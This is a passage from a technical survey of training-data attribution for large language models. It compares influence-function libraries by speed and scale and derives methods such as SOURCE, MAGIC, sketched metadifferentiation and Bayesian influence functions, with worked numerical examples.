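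For each layer and operation, the software in *dattri-LLM* estimates whether building the full gradients or using their factors would take less computation, then uses that method. Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410M with sequences of 32 to 2,048 tokens. For sequences of up to 512 tokens, always building the full gradients took 16–50% longer than following the estimate. At 2,048 tokens, always using the factors took about 17% longer than following the estimate.

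Factoring reduces storage only fourfold in this example, so a billion tokens would still need petabytes. Libraries that store gradients for large datasets therefore usually compress them as well, although compression, unlike factoring, loses information. LoGra, the compression method in LogIX, multiplies $a_t$ and $g_t$ by small matrices before combining them. If each vector shrinks to 64 numbers, the full gradient of the layer has only 4,096 entries, and the factored form is smaller only for sequences shorter than 32 tokens. It is therefore usually better to store compressed gradients in full form.

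### Storing gradients or scoring on the fly

To build a stored index, the software goes through the training data once, computes each example's gradient, usually compresses it, and writes it to disk. A later query needs only one new gradient, which the software compares with those on disk. Scoring on the fly, like the query batching in the 2023 study, keeps only the query gradients and discards each training gradient after use. This takes little disk space and doesn't require compression, but new queries require another pass through the data.

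Choe and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, using one A100 GPU. EK-FAC, scoring on the fly, processed 12.2 pairs of query and training example per second. LogIX, reading from a 3.5-terabyte index, processed about 79,000 per second, roughly 6,500 times as many. They estimate that 256 queries would take 11,300 GPU-hours with EK-FAC.

The 6,500-fold gain excludes the time needed to fill the index, which is about 59 hours at the fastest reported speed. Scoring the first 256 queries takes less than two more hours, so the overall speedup for them is about 185-fold, and it grows with every further batch. The EK-FAC baseline also handled only four queries at a time, whereas Grosse and colleagues had fitted about 50 into memory by compressing them. A baseline with similar batching would probably have been much faster. In tests on smaller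 models, EK-FAC was slightly more accurate than LoGra.

An index therefore makes the most sense for someone who expects many queries and has the disk space. Storage rather than computing time limited Choe and colleagues to a billion tokens. Scoring on the fly is better for a few fixed queries or a corpus too large to index.

### The libraries in order of release

The Kronfluence repository dates from 12 March 2024, according to GitHub. The library made the EK-FAC calculation of the 2023 study available to anyone with a trained model and its data. The user defines the task, and the library fits K-FAC or EK-FAC factors and returns a score for every pair of query and training example. It can use several GPUs, either by giving each one a full copy of the model (distributed data parallel) or by splitting the weights among them (fully sharded data parallel). The README lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct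 as a supported model and recommends LogIX for larger models or many queries. The changelog for version 1.0.1 lists SOURCE as a planned addition, but comparisons from 2026 still list only influence functions for Kronfluence.

There is also a small teaching version, simple-influence, which implements EK-FAC and SOURCE in PyTorch, the framework that the other libraries use too.

LogIX may be the older project. *LogIX*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, says the repository was created in September 2023, though it may have been private at first. Choe and colleagues presented the library in May 2024. They objected that earlier tools wrapped the gradient calculation in their own interfaces, which made them hard to combine with software for training large models. LogIX instead attaches to a user's existing training code through hooks, small functions that PyTorch runs whenever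 data passes through a layer. It loads the next block of gradients while scoring the current one to keep the disk from slowing the calculation. With a stored index, users could run hundreds of queries against a billion tokens without going through the training data again.

The LogIX README lists FSDP as a supported feature, but Liu and colleagues state that LogIX supports only DDP. DDP requires the whole model to fit on each GPU, so anyone planning to use LogIX on a very large model should first test whether FSDP works.

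Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) built *dattri* to make methods comparable. The library offers one interface for influence functions, TracIn (which compares gradients at several checkpoints), representer points (which use the network's last layer) and TRAK. They also published the retrained models needed for such comparisons, so other researchers can test a new method without repeating the training: 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two small image classifiers, and 100 models trained on random halves of the data for each of several tasks.

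The models in this benchmark are tiny compared with typical language models. The largest, a music generator, has 13.3 million parameters, and influence functions ran out of time or memory on it. The developers later added the methods EK-FAC, DataInf and LoGra.

EleutherAI's Bergson followed, with a repository dating from May 2025 (Ecosyste.ms, *Bergson*) and a paper published in June 2026. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe its versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar as the first in open source, though the claim about SOURCE is uncertain because the library simple-influence also includes it. Bergson made it possible to compare these methods with EK-FAC in one program, and it includes a command for measuring LDS. Users can store gradients or compute scores on the fly. For large indexes, they can use FAISS, a library that finds approximate nearest neighbours without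 comparing the query with every entry.

MAGIC backpropagates through the training run, which requires the state of the model at every step, in reverse order. Saving every state would fill the disk, so the original algorithm saves about $\log N$ states for a run of $N$ steps and recomputes the others, which takes computation proportional to $N \log N$. Quirke and colleagues added a variant that reduces the computation to a multiple of $N$ by saving about $\sqrt{N}$ states. For 10,000 steps, the variant saves roughly 100 states instead of about 13.

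Bergson can also trace behaviour that has no single correct text. The user generates several answers to a prompt and has a judge model grade them. The library then turns the grades into a reinforcement learning objective and uses its gradient as the query.

EleutherAI's *Bergson* has changed since its paper. Version 2.4.0, from October 2026, includes a leaderboard of methods and ASTRA, Wang and colleagues' refinement of EK-FAC. The package description also mentions runs across several machines on models with more than 70 billion parameters.

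The newest library is dattri-LLM, from September 2026, which shares some developers with dattri. Like LogIX, it captures gradients through hooks. The user wraps an existing training call in a block of code that turns on the capture, without changing the training code itself. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with three common training programs, including the one used to train the OLMo models. Users can therefore collect gradients during an ordinary training run and score them later without reloading the model. Liu and colleagues link to the source code in the abstract, although in the reproducibility statement they promise an official release once a venue accepts the paper.

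The table shows the largest models that each library completed in tests by Quirke and colleagues or Liu and colleagues. "Product" means the product of two gradients, without any curvature.

| Library | Main methods | Largest model | Several GPUs | Stored gradients | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | K-FAC, EK-FAC | 32B (product), 14B (EK-FAC) | DDP, FSDP | No | No dedicated feature |
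| LogIX | Influence functions with LoGra | 32B, compressed | DDP; sources disagree on FSDP | Yes, compressed | Uses LoRA-like layers to compress gradients |
| dattri | LiSSA, Arnoldi, TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC, DataInf and others | 1.5B (product), 0.77B (EK-FAC) | No | Partial | Through DataInf |
| Bergson | MAGIC, SOURCE, TrackStar, EK-FAC, ASTRA and others | 110B (product), 14B (EK-FAC) | DDP, FSDP, several machines | Yes, compressed or not | Yes |
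| dattri-LLM | EK-FAC, TracIn, AdamW-influence and others | 110B, compressed | DDP, FSDP | Yes, compressed or not | Yes |

The largest model size reported for a library depends heavily on the test and is not a fixed limit of the software. Quirke and colleagues ran EK-FAC in Kronfluence on a model with 14 billion parameters using eight A100 GPUs, while Liu and colleagues got no further than 3 billion with four H200s.

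Bergson and dattri-LLM can restrict the calculation to the small matrices that LoRA trains, which makes every gradient far smaller. LogIX adds similar matrices to any model, but only to compress its gradients. Kronfluence should be able to score LoRA's matrices because they are linear layers. However, Quirke and colleagues found that Kronfluence's FSDP helper fails on models with frozen weights, and LoRA freezes all the original weights.

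### How much faster is the newest library?

Liu and colleagues timed dattri-LLM against LogIX, Bergson and Kronfluence on eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Each run used four H200 GPUs, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, to score 512 sequences of Wikipedia text against one query, or against four for the two largest models. Each sequence was 512 tokens long. They tested the plain gradient product, K-FAC and EK-FAC, gave each library the largest batch size that worked, and excluded model loading time. On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many sequences per second as the fastest competitor in each configuration.

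These are the speeds for EK-FAC, in training sequences per second. A dash means that the run did not complete.

| Model size | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 337 | 49.9 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 3B | 116 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7B | 83.9 | 24.2 | 0.5 | – |
| 32B | 16.1 | 6.9 | – | – |
| 110B | 5.6 | – | – | – |

The comparison with LogIX is the most informative, because both it and dattri-LLM compressed the gradients to the same size. dattri-LLM's speed lead shrinks from 6.8 times on the smallest model to 2.3 times at 32 billion parameters. Bergson and Kronfluence computed the curvature without compression, which is a much larger computation. Bergson did complete the plain gradient product at 110 billion parameters, processing 4.9 sequences per second compared with 6.9 for dattri-LLM.

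In a second test, Liu and colleagues ran all four libraries on Pythia-410M with the same batch size on a single A40 GPU. Uncompressed EK-FAC with one query took 223 seconds in dattri-LLM, 278 in Bergson and 347 in Kronfluence, so most of the hundredfold gap at 3 billion parameters probably comes from compression rather than faster code. For the plain gradient product, Bergson or Kronfluence was a second or two faster than dattri-LLM in three of the four settings.

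The main test also used only 512 sequences, so the one-time work of fitting and decomposing the curvature factors made up a large share of the total computation. That share would be much smaller with millions of sequences, and the ranking on a real corpus could therefore be different.

Compression can also reduce accuracy. On OLMo-3-7B, compression cut the time for EK-FAC in dattri-LLM from 3,444 seconds to 126, but the rank correlation with actual retraining fell from 0.40 to 0.30. On GPT-2, the compressed version did slightly better than the full version.

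dattri-LLM's developers ran these tests. They chose the workload and presumably know how to tune their own library better than the others, but they published the settings and included the tests in which their library's lead was small or absent. Nobody has yet published an independent comparison of all four libraries.

### Evidence of use

Several papers name Kronfluence as the software behind their results. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) used it on six small language models and a sample of 100,000 web documents, each cut to 300 tokens. On OLMo-2-1B, one query took about 16 hours on a single V100, an older GPU. At that rate, a hundred million documents would take about 16,000 GPU-hours per query, so Kronfluence alone does not make it practical for a small group to analyze a whole pretraining corpus. *From Reweighting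 to Rewriting* (2026) used Kronfluence to compute all its influence scores for fine-tuning data and kept most of the default settings.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the method to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Its code builds on Kronfluence, but the researchers could not release it because it is part of a company's internal infrastructure. The paper is also not really an example of outside use of Kronfluence, since Bae is a co-author.

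Some groups wrote their own code instead. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares its own EK-FAC implementation with Kronfluence. In attention layers, where many models merge several weight matrices into one, the new code fits separate factors for each attention head. The paper notes that Kronfluence does not, but that this should have little effect on the scores. The comparison suggests that other researchers had studied Kronfluence closely, but not that they relied on it.

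Bergson has at least one documented user outside EleutherAI. Liu and colleagues ran it as a competitor in their benchmark and got four of its methods working on GPT-2, including MAGIC and SOURCE. Their MAGIC results closely matched retraining. This shows that outsiders can run the library, but not that they would choose it for their own research. An earlier study that used Bergson to trace emergent misalignment came from the library's developers.

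Popularity figures are little help in comparing these libraries. GitHub showed 80 stars for Kronfluence in July 2024, while Ecosyste.ms recorded 40 for LogIX in May 2024 and 25 for Bergson in September 2025. These counts are old and come from different dates, so they can't be used to rank the libraries. People use stars as bookmarks, and many never install the software. Download counts are not much better, since automated tests can install the same package repeatedly, and someone who downloads a library may never get a result from it.

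Kronfluence has no paper of its own, so papers that use it usually cite the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues. A citation of that study may refer to the software, the mathematics or the findings about Anthropic's models, and readers can only tell which from the text of the citing paper. Similarly, a citation of Choe and colleagues may refer to the LoGra method rather than the LogIX library.

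## The mathematics of attribution for models not trained to convergence

SOURCE and MAGIC, two methods in the Bergson library, suit models whose training stopped before the loss reached its minimum. They differentiate the training run, or an approximation of it, so their scores depend on the optimizer and the length of the run.

### Why early stopping breaks the formula

If training stops early, the gradient of the loss is not zero at the trained parameters, so the classical derivation, which differentiates the zero-gradient condition, does not apply. One can still evaluate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$ at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), but the result estimates how far the minimum would move, which can differ greatly from how far the parameters moved during training.

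Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss is a bowl with curvature $\sigma = 1$ along one axis and $\sigma = 0.01$ along the other. Gradient descent runs for $K = 100$ steps with a learning rate (step size) of $\eta = 0.1$. One training example has a constant gradient of $g = 1$ along each axis, and its weight in the loss rises by a small $\epsilon$. Let $r_k$ be the derivative of a parameter with respect to $\epsilon$ after $k$ steps. Each step shrinks the shift so far and adds a new push:

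$$r_{k+1} = (1-\eta\sigma)\, r_k - \eta g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_K = -\,\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}\, g .$$

The shift is 1.0 along the steep axis and 9.5 along the flat one. The classical formula, $g/\sigma$, gives 1 and 100. This is correct for the steep axis, where training has finished, but about ten times too large for the flat axis, where 100 steps cover less than a tenth of the distance to the minimum.

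The formula also gives an example the same score whether it appeared at the beginning or the end of training, because it uses only the final weights. This is a particular problem for models trained in stages. Scoring pretraining and fine-tuning data together treats the final weights as optimal for both, even though fine-tuning may have erased some of what the model learned in pretraining.

The PBRF avoids the problem by describing a local adjustment of the finished model. Unrolling instead follows the example's effect through the original run.

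### Unrolling

The derivation treats training as one long calculation and differentiates it with the chain rule. Stochastic gradient descent updates the model's weights using a batch of $B$ examples at each step. The derivation multiplies the loss on an example $z_m$ by $1+\epsilon$ wherever the example appears, so that $\epsilon = 0$ is the real run and $\epsilon = -1$ removes the example. If $z_m$ appears once in the batch at step $k$, it directly contributes $-\frac{\eta_k}{B} g_k$ to the derivative of the weights with respect to $\epsilon$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $g_k$ is the gradient of the example's loss at that step.

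Every later step then changes that contribution. A small displacement of the weights before step $k$ becomes $J_k$ times as large after it, where

$$J_k = \frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\theta_k} = I - \eta_k H_k$$

is the Jacobian of the step and $H_k$ the Hessian of the loss on that batch. Multiplying the Jacobians of all later steps carries the displacement to the end of training at step $T$. With $\delta_k$ for the number of times $z_m$ occurs in batch $k$, the total is

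$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\; J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+2}\,J_{k+1}\; g_k .$$

In the two-parameter model, suppose the example appears only in the first of the 100 steps. The remaining 99 steps shrink its push by a factor of $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003, along the steep axis, but only by $0.999^{99}$, or about 0.91, along the flat one. If the example appears only in the last step, its full push remains along both axes.

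This derivation needs neither a unique minimum nor a finished run. Like the classical formula, however, it gives only a first-order estimate.

One can compute the product from either end. Working forwards, the program updates the response $r_t = d\theta_t/d\epsilon$ alongside the weights, as in the example above. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that this takes constant memory however long training lasts. But each run through training follows only one training example or one fixed group, so scoring each document separately in a corpus of a million would take a million runs.

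The program starts from the gradient of a query and multiplies it by the Jacobians in reverse order, so one pass gives the influence of every training example on that query. This requires a lot of memory because the program needs the weights from every step, starting with the last. The popular optimizer Adam also stores two running averages for each weight, so the weights and averages for a model with 2 billion parameters take 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Saving them after each of 10,000 steps would take 240 terabytes.

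*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that, as of May 2024, the largest network to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters. Satoshi Hara and others did this in 2019. For larger models, they unrolled only the last pass through the data, which misses any effect an example had earlier in training. Hydra, a 2021 method by Yuanyuan Chen and others, sets the Hessians to zero, which makes every Jacobian the identity matrix. In the two-parameter model, this gives a shift of 10 along both axes, which is nearly right for the flat axis and ten times too large for the steep one.

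### SOURCE

SOURCE replaces the thousands of Jacobians with averages from a few checkpoints. The derivation in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* begins by asking for the average effect over random choices of batches, since the effect in any single run is noisy. On average, $z_m$ occurs $B/N$ times per batch in a dataset of $N$ examples. The derivation then cuts the run into $L$ segments and makes two assumptions:

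- Within a segment, the average Hessian $\bar H$, the average gradient $\bar g$ of the example and the learning rate $\bar\eta$ stay the same.
- Hessians and gradients at different steps are statistically independent, so the average of a product equals the product of the averages.

Neither assumption is strictly true. The loss landscape changes as the weights move, and the weights at one step largely determine those at the next. Using more segments makes the assumption of uniformity more accurate, but it requires more computation and does not remove the correlations between steps.

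Under these assumptions, a displacement that enters a segment of $K$ steps leaves it multiplied by

$$\bar S = (I - \bar\eta \bar H)^K \approx \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H).$$

The matrix exponential is the limit of many small steps of this kind. It scales each direction of curvature separately, multiplying a direction with curvature $\sigma$ by $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$.

The pushes that $z_m$ gives during the segment form a geometric series, because a push from $j$ steps before the end has passed through $j$ identical Jacobians:

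$$\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \bar\eta\,(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^{j}\,\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\big(I-(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g \approx \frac{1}{N}\,F(\bar H)\,\bar g,$$

$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

$F$ replaces the $1/\sigma$ in the classical formula. The table compares $F$, $1/\sigma$ and an inverse with damping $\lambda = 1/(\eta K) = 0.1$, for $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$.

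| Curvature $\sigma$ | Plain inverse $1/\sigma$ | SOURCE, $F(\sigma)$ | Damped inverse $1/(\sigma+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |

The damped inverse is never more than about 23% below $F$, whatever the learning rate and the number of steps. Ordinary damped influence functions are therefore nearly the same as SOURCE with a single segment. This means that damping, besides making the matrix invertible, represents the limited length of training, with more steps or a higher learning rate corresponding to less damping. Users of influence functions normally choose the damping by hand. The baseline in the SOURCE experiments used $10^{-8}$, which would leave the value for $\sigma = 0.01$ in the table at almost exactly 100.

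Even with a single segment, SOURCE averages the Hessian and the gradients over the segment's checkpoints, while influence functions take both from the final weights.

Adam multiplies each parameter's step by a separate factor. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the same derivation gives approximately $(\bar H + \lambda P^{-1})^{-1}\bar g$. Parameters with smaller factors are damped more, because training moves them more slowly.

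#### Training in two stages

With several segments, SOURCE adds up the contributions and passes each one through all later segments:

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} \approx -\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar S_L \cdots \bar S_{\ell+1}\; \bar r_\ell .$$

Segments can also represent separate stages with different data, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. The effect of a pretraining document on the fine-tuned model is then $-\bar S_2\,\bar r_1$, where $\bar r_1$ uses the number of documents in the pretraining set. Suppose both stages of the two-parameter model have 100 steps and the same learning rate and curvature. Fine-tuning multiplies the document's effect by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, along the steep axis and by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90, along the flat one. The document affects the final model almost entirely through directions that fine-tuning hardly changed.

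The experiments used six checkpoints in three segments. EK-FAC supplies the curvature values, so the program only has to apply $F$ and the exponential to a list of numbers. But it must fit EK-FAC and compute the training gradients at every checkpoint, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions. A faster version first averages the weights within each segment and takes three times as much as influence functions. Neither version requires a record of when the model saw each document, because SOURCE estimates an average over possible training orders.

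### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by computing the unrolled derivative exactly. It gives each of the $n$ training examples a weight $w_i$, with 1 for normal training and 0 for removal, and fixes everything else, including the initial parameters and the order of the data. Training is then a function $\mathcal{A}$ from example weights to a model, and the loss on a query is $f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$. The gradient of $f$ at $w = (1,\dots,1)$ gives the influence of each training example on that query. Gradients through a whole training run are also called metagradients.

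The computation runs backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state of the optimizer, which includes the model's weights and any running averages.
2. Recover the state and the batch from one step earlier.
3. Differentiate that single update with respect to the weights of the examples in the batch, and add the results to their scores.
4. Differentiate the same update with respect to the state. This gives the gradient for the earlier state, from which the program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the start of training.

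MAGIC recovers the earlier states without storing them all by using REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). REPLAY relies on fully deterministic training, so it can recreate any state by restarting from an earlier one. It splits the run into $k$ segments and saves only the starting state of each. It then splits the last segment into $k$ parts in the same way, and keeps splitting the last part until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. After backpropagating through these states, it deletes them and recreates the ones before them.

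For a run of $T$ steps, this requires storing roughly $k\log_k T$ states and as much computation as $1+\log_k T$ training runs, not counting the backpropagation. With 10,000 steps, that is about 40 states and five runs for $k = 10$, or about 200 states and three runs for $k = 100$.

Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that, in practice, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute per query as training the model. For one query on a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the compute those two methods need hardly changes with the number of queries, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each one, so a thousand queries would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

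#### One particular model

Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, and no method can predict the random variation around that average. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and batch order, and ask how a specific model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data. This question has a single correct answer, so perfect prediction is possible in principle.

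A score from one run can reflect an accident of that run, such as which documents shared a batch. To estimate a document's general effect, researchers can average MAGIC scores over several runs with different seeds, which takes several times as much compute. SOURCE is designed to estimate the average over batch orders. This difference in targets matters when comparing the two methods' accuracy.

#### The smoothness requirement

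An exact gradient is useful only if the function is reasonably smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training setups are often infinite and generally don't help in choosing better settings. A tiny change in the data weights can change the course of training, which makes the gradient at one point a poor predictor of the function's value nearby.

They test for this by comparing slopes. For a direction $v$ in the space of weights and a small step $h$, they train with weights $w$, $w+hv$ and $w+2hv$, and compute

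$$\frac{\big|\,f(w+2hv) - 2f(w+hv) + f(w)\,\big|}{h^2}.$$

A small value means the slope changes slowly. The test needs only three training runs and no metagradients, so errors in the gradient calculation cannot affect it.

If a setup fails the test, the developer has to change the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that finding a smooth version can take work. Adam may be part of the difficulty, because it divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. The version of Adam in their paper adds a small constant under the root, probably for this reason.

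A simpler remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This excludes the data from those steps, so it cannot measure how the earliest documents shaped a model. The exclusion matters less for fine-tuning, where the starting weights already come from a long pretraining run. Both language-model tests in the MAGIC paper used fine-tuning.

Even with a smooth setup, MAGIC extrapolates linearly. Its predictions are nearly perfect when a random 1% of the data is removed and get worse as more is removed.

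### Serving many queries at once

The cost per query is the main obstacle to using MAGIC widely. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce it by exploiting the fact that differentiation is linear. Let $J$ now stand for the matrix of derivatives of the final model parameters with respect to the $n$ data weights, and let the columns of $V$ be the gradients of $k$ queries. The full table of influences is

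$$Y = V^\top J,$$

with one row per query and one column per training example. MAGIC computes one row at a time. If the backward pass starts from a mixture $Vz$ of the query gradients, it returns $z^\top Y$, the same mixture of the rows. One pass can therefore carry information about every query.

With only $m < k$ passes, the method estimates each row by projecting it onto the span of the $m$ measured mixtures. This requires the inner product of each unknown row $Y_q$ with each measured mixture $u = z^\top Y$. The product can be computed without knowing $Y_q$ because it equals $v_q^\top (J u^\top)$, where $v_q$ is the gradient of query $q$ and $Ju^\top$ is the change in the final parameters when all the data weights shift in proportion to $u$. A single forward pass, of the kind that updates the response during training, computes $Ju^\top$ for all queries. Each backward pass therefore comes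 with a forward pass, so 50 measurements take somewhat more than a tenth of the compute of the 500 backward passes they replace.

The best mixtures to measure depend on the purpose. Suppose one query has a row of length 10, three others share a row of length 1 at right angles to it, and there is time for only one pass. Measuring the long row reconstructs the table most closely, with a relative error of only 17%, but gives no information about the other three queries. The highest average LDS comes from measuring the short row, because that average counts all queries equally.

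Chen and colleagues wrote one algorithm for reconstruction, MAGE, and another for attribution, SPELL. MAGE mixes the queries along the main directions in which their gradients vary. SPELL starts the same way and then divides each query by the estimated length of its row, so that long rows do not dominate. Each beat the other low-computation methods at its own task, but both are still much less accurate than MAGIC. For 500 queries on a small language model, 50 passes with SPELL reached an LDS of 0.39, compared with 0.995 for exact computation of all the rows, so the reduction in computation is useful only to someone who can accept rough rankings.

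#### Sketches made before the query is known

Chen and colleagues credit the idea for the forward pass to Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026). Gunn's own method is designed for queries that are not known in advance, and is not limited to linear predictions.

The program first chooses a random direction $\psi$ in the space of data weights and runs training with the weights shifted by $z\psi$, keeping $z$ as a symbol. Every number in the calculation becomes a short polynomial in $z$, with high powers dropped. The coefficients in the trained model describe its first-order, second-order and higher-order responses to the shift. The program repeats this for many random directions and stores the results. Later, a user can evaluate a query on the stored polynomial models and combine the outputs to estimate the effect of removing any small set of examples.

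Higher-order terms capture interactions between the removed examples. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 1, 2 and 6, the first-order estimate after removing the 6 was 2.0, and the true value was 1.5. Adding the second-order term gives 1.67, and adding the third-order term gives 1.56. Gunn argues that methods that only add up individual influences cannot improve in this way, however much computation they use, and may fail when someone removes many closely related documents.

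The guarantee requires stability, which means that the higher-order terms of $f$ shrink quickly enough. For a prediction error of $\varepsilon$, training compute and storage both grow by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so an error of 0.1 requires roughly a hundred times the training compute and a hundred stored models. Gunn checked stability only in a small set of experiments with microgpt, so it is unknown whether large language models meet the condition.

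### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues do without both the Hessian and the training run. They consider a cloud of parameter settings $w$ around the trained weights $w^*$, with the density

$$p_\gamma(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$. Settings with a low training loss are more likely, and $\gamma$ keeps the cloud close to $w^*$. Raising the weight of one example makes settings with a low loss on that example more likely still. The resulting change in the average of an output $\phi$ is

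$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i,\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\big(\ell_i(w),\,\phi(w)\big).$$

A training example helps with a query if the loss on the query tends to be low wherever the loss on the example is low.

The example with 1, 2 and 6 shows how a covariance can replace an inverse Hessian. With squared-error loss and $\gamma = 0$, the density is a bell curve around 3 with a variance of 1/6. The covariance between $(6-\theta)^2$ and $\theta$ is $-6 \times 1/6 = -1$, so the Bayesian influence of the 6 is 1. Removing it should lower the fitted value by about 1, as the classical formula also predicts. The variance is the inverse of the summed curvature, so sampling gives the inverse without computing it directly. In general, damped influence functions are the leading term of the Bayesian version, which also includes higher-order effects of the shape of the loss.

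Kreer and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise and a pull towards $w^*$. At each draw they record the losses on the training examples and the queries. This works for any differentiable architecture, and one set of draws also gives the influence of every token on every other. But each draw requires a pass over all the examples under study, so they recommend EK-FAC for many queries on a large dataset, and their own method for smaller or more detailed comparisons.

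The method is defined at any checkpoint, but if training has not converged, the samples drift towards a lower loss by an amount that depends on $\gamma$. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$ or the amount of noise, and that the sampler may not reach the intended distribution in a neural network. Like influence functions, the method ignores the order of the training data.

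### Multi-stage EK-FAC

A fine-tuned model sometimes has a different output layer from the pretrained one, for instance two categories in place of a vocabulary. The pretraining loss then has no meaning at the fine-tuned weights, and ordinary influence functions cannot trace an answer to the pretraining data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* links the two models by assuming that fine-tuning minimises

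$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}\rVert^2,$$

the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights $\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}$. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating shows that a small change in the pretrained weights changes the fine-tuned weights $\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}$ by $\alpha(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ times as much. Combining this with the classical formula for pretraining gives, up to a constant factor,

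$$\nabla m(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\mathrm{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\mathrm{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{\mathrm{pt}}(z,\theta^{\mathrm{pt}}),$$

where $m$ is the output to explain and $z$ a pretraining document. Damped EK-FAC approximations replace both Hessians.

Real fine-tuning rarely includes such a penalty. To support the assumption, the paper shows that fine-tuning moved the weight vectors of two public models by no more than 8% of their length. This small change makes a first-order link between the original and fine-tuned models more plausible, but it does not show that fine-tuning reached the minimum of the penalised loss.

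The link plays the same role as $\bar S_2$ in SOURCE, and it also gives more weight to directions that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it keeps 91% of a pretraining document's effect at a curvature of 0.01, almost the same as in the SOURCE example. At a curvature of 1 it keeps 9%, where SOURCE keeps almost nothing, because the penalty always pulls the weights towards their old values, whereas ordinary training keeps erasing those values for as long as it runs. SOURCE is therefore closer to what happens in fine-tuning, and it does not assume that either stage has converged. The paper does not compare the two in experiments because no code for SOURCE was available to its authors.

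To save time, the method scores only documents whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) resemble the query's, so it will miss influential documents on other subjects, much as the TF-IDF filter did in the 2023 study.

### Distributional attribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define a training example's influence as the change that removing it causes in the distribution of models that different random seeds can produce. This change can be measured in the average output or in its variance, among other ways. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A method that measures only changes in the average would have ranked the second point too low.

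Mlodozeniec and colleagues also attribute the poor results of leave-one-out tests to noise. When only a few models are retrained, a weak correlation between predicted and measured effects may be due more to random differences between training runs than to any fault in the attribution method.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which influence functions are correct in a neural network. It shows that the unrolled response of a model trained with stochastic gradient descent converges to the influence formula, plus a component along directions in which the loss is completely flat. The loss does not have to be convex (bowl-shaped) or have a unique minimum, but training must approach a local minimum, so the theorem does not support the formula for a run that stops early.

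The function $F(\sigma) = (1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$ makes the reasoning easier to follow, although the proof is more general:

- For positive curvature, $F$ approaches $1/\sigma$ as the number of steps $K$ grows, which is the influence formula.
- For zero curvature, $F$ equals $\eta K$ and grows forever. The theorem therefore assumes that the example's gradient has no component in flat directions at the minimum. Whatever response is left there depends on the history of the run, and influence functions omit it.
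- For negative curvature, as at a saddle point, $F$ grows exponentially. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = -0.1$, it is about 17 after 100 steps and 220,000 after 1,000. The theorem excludes runs that end at such points.

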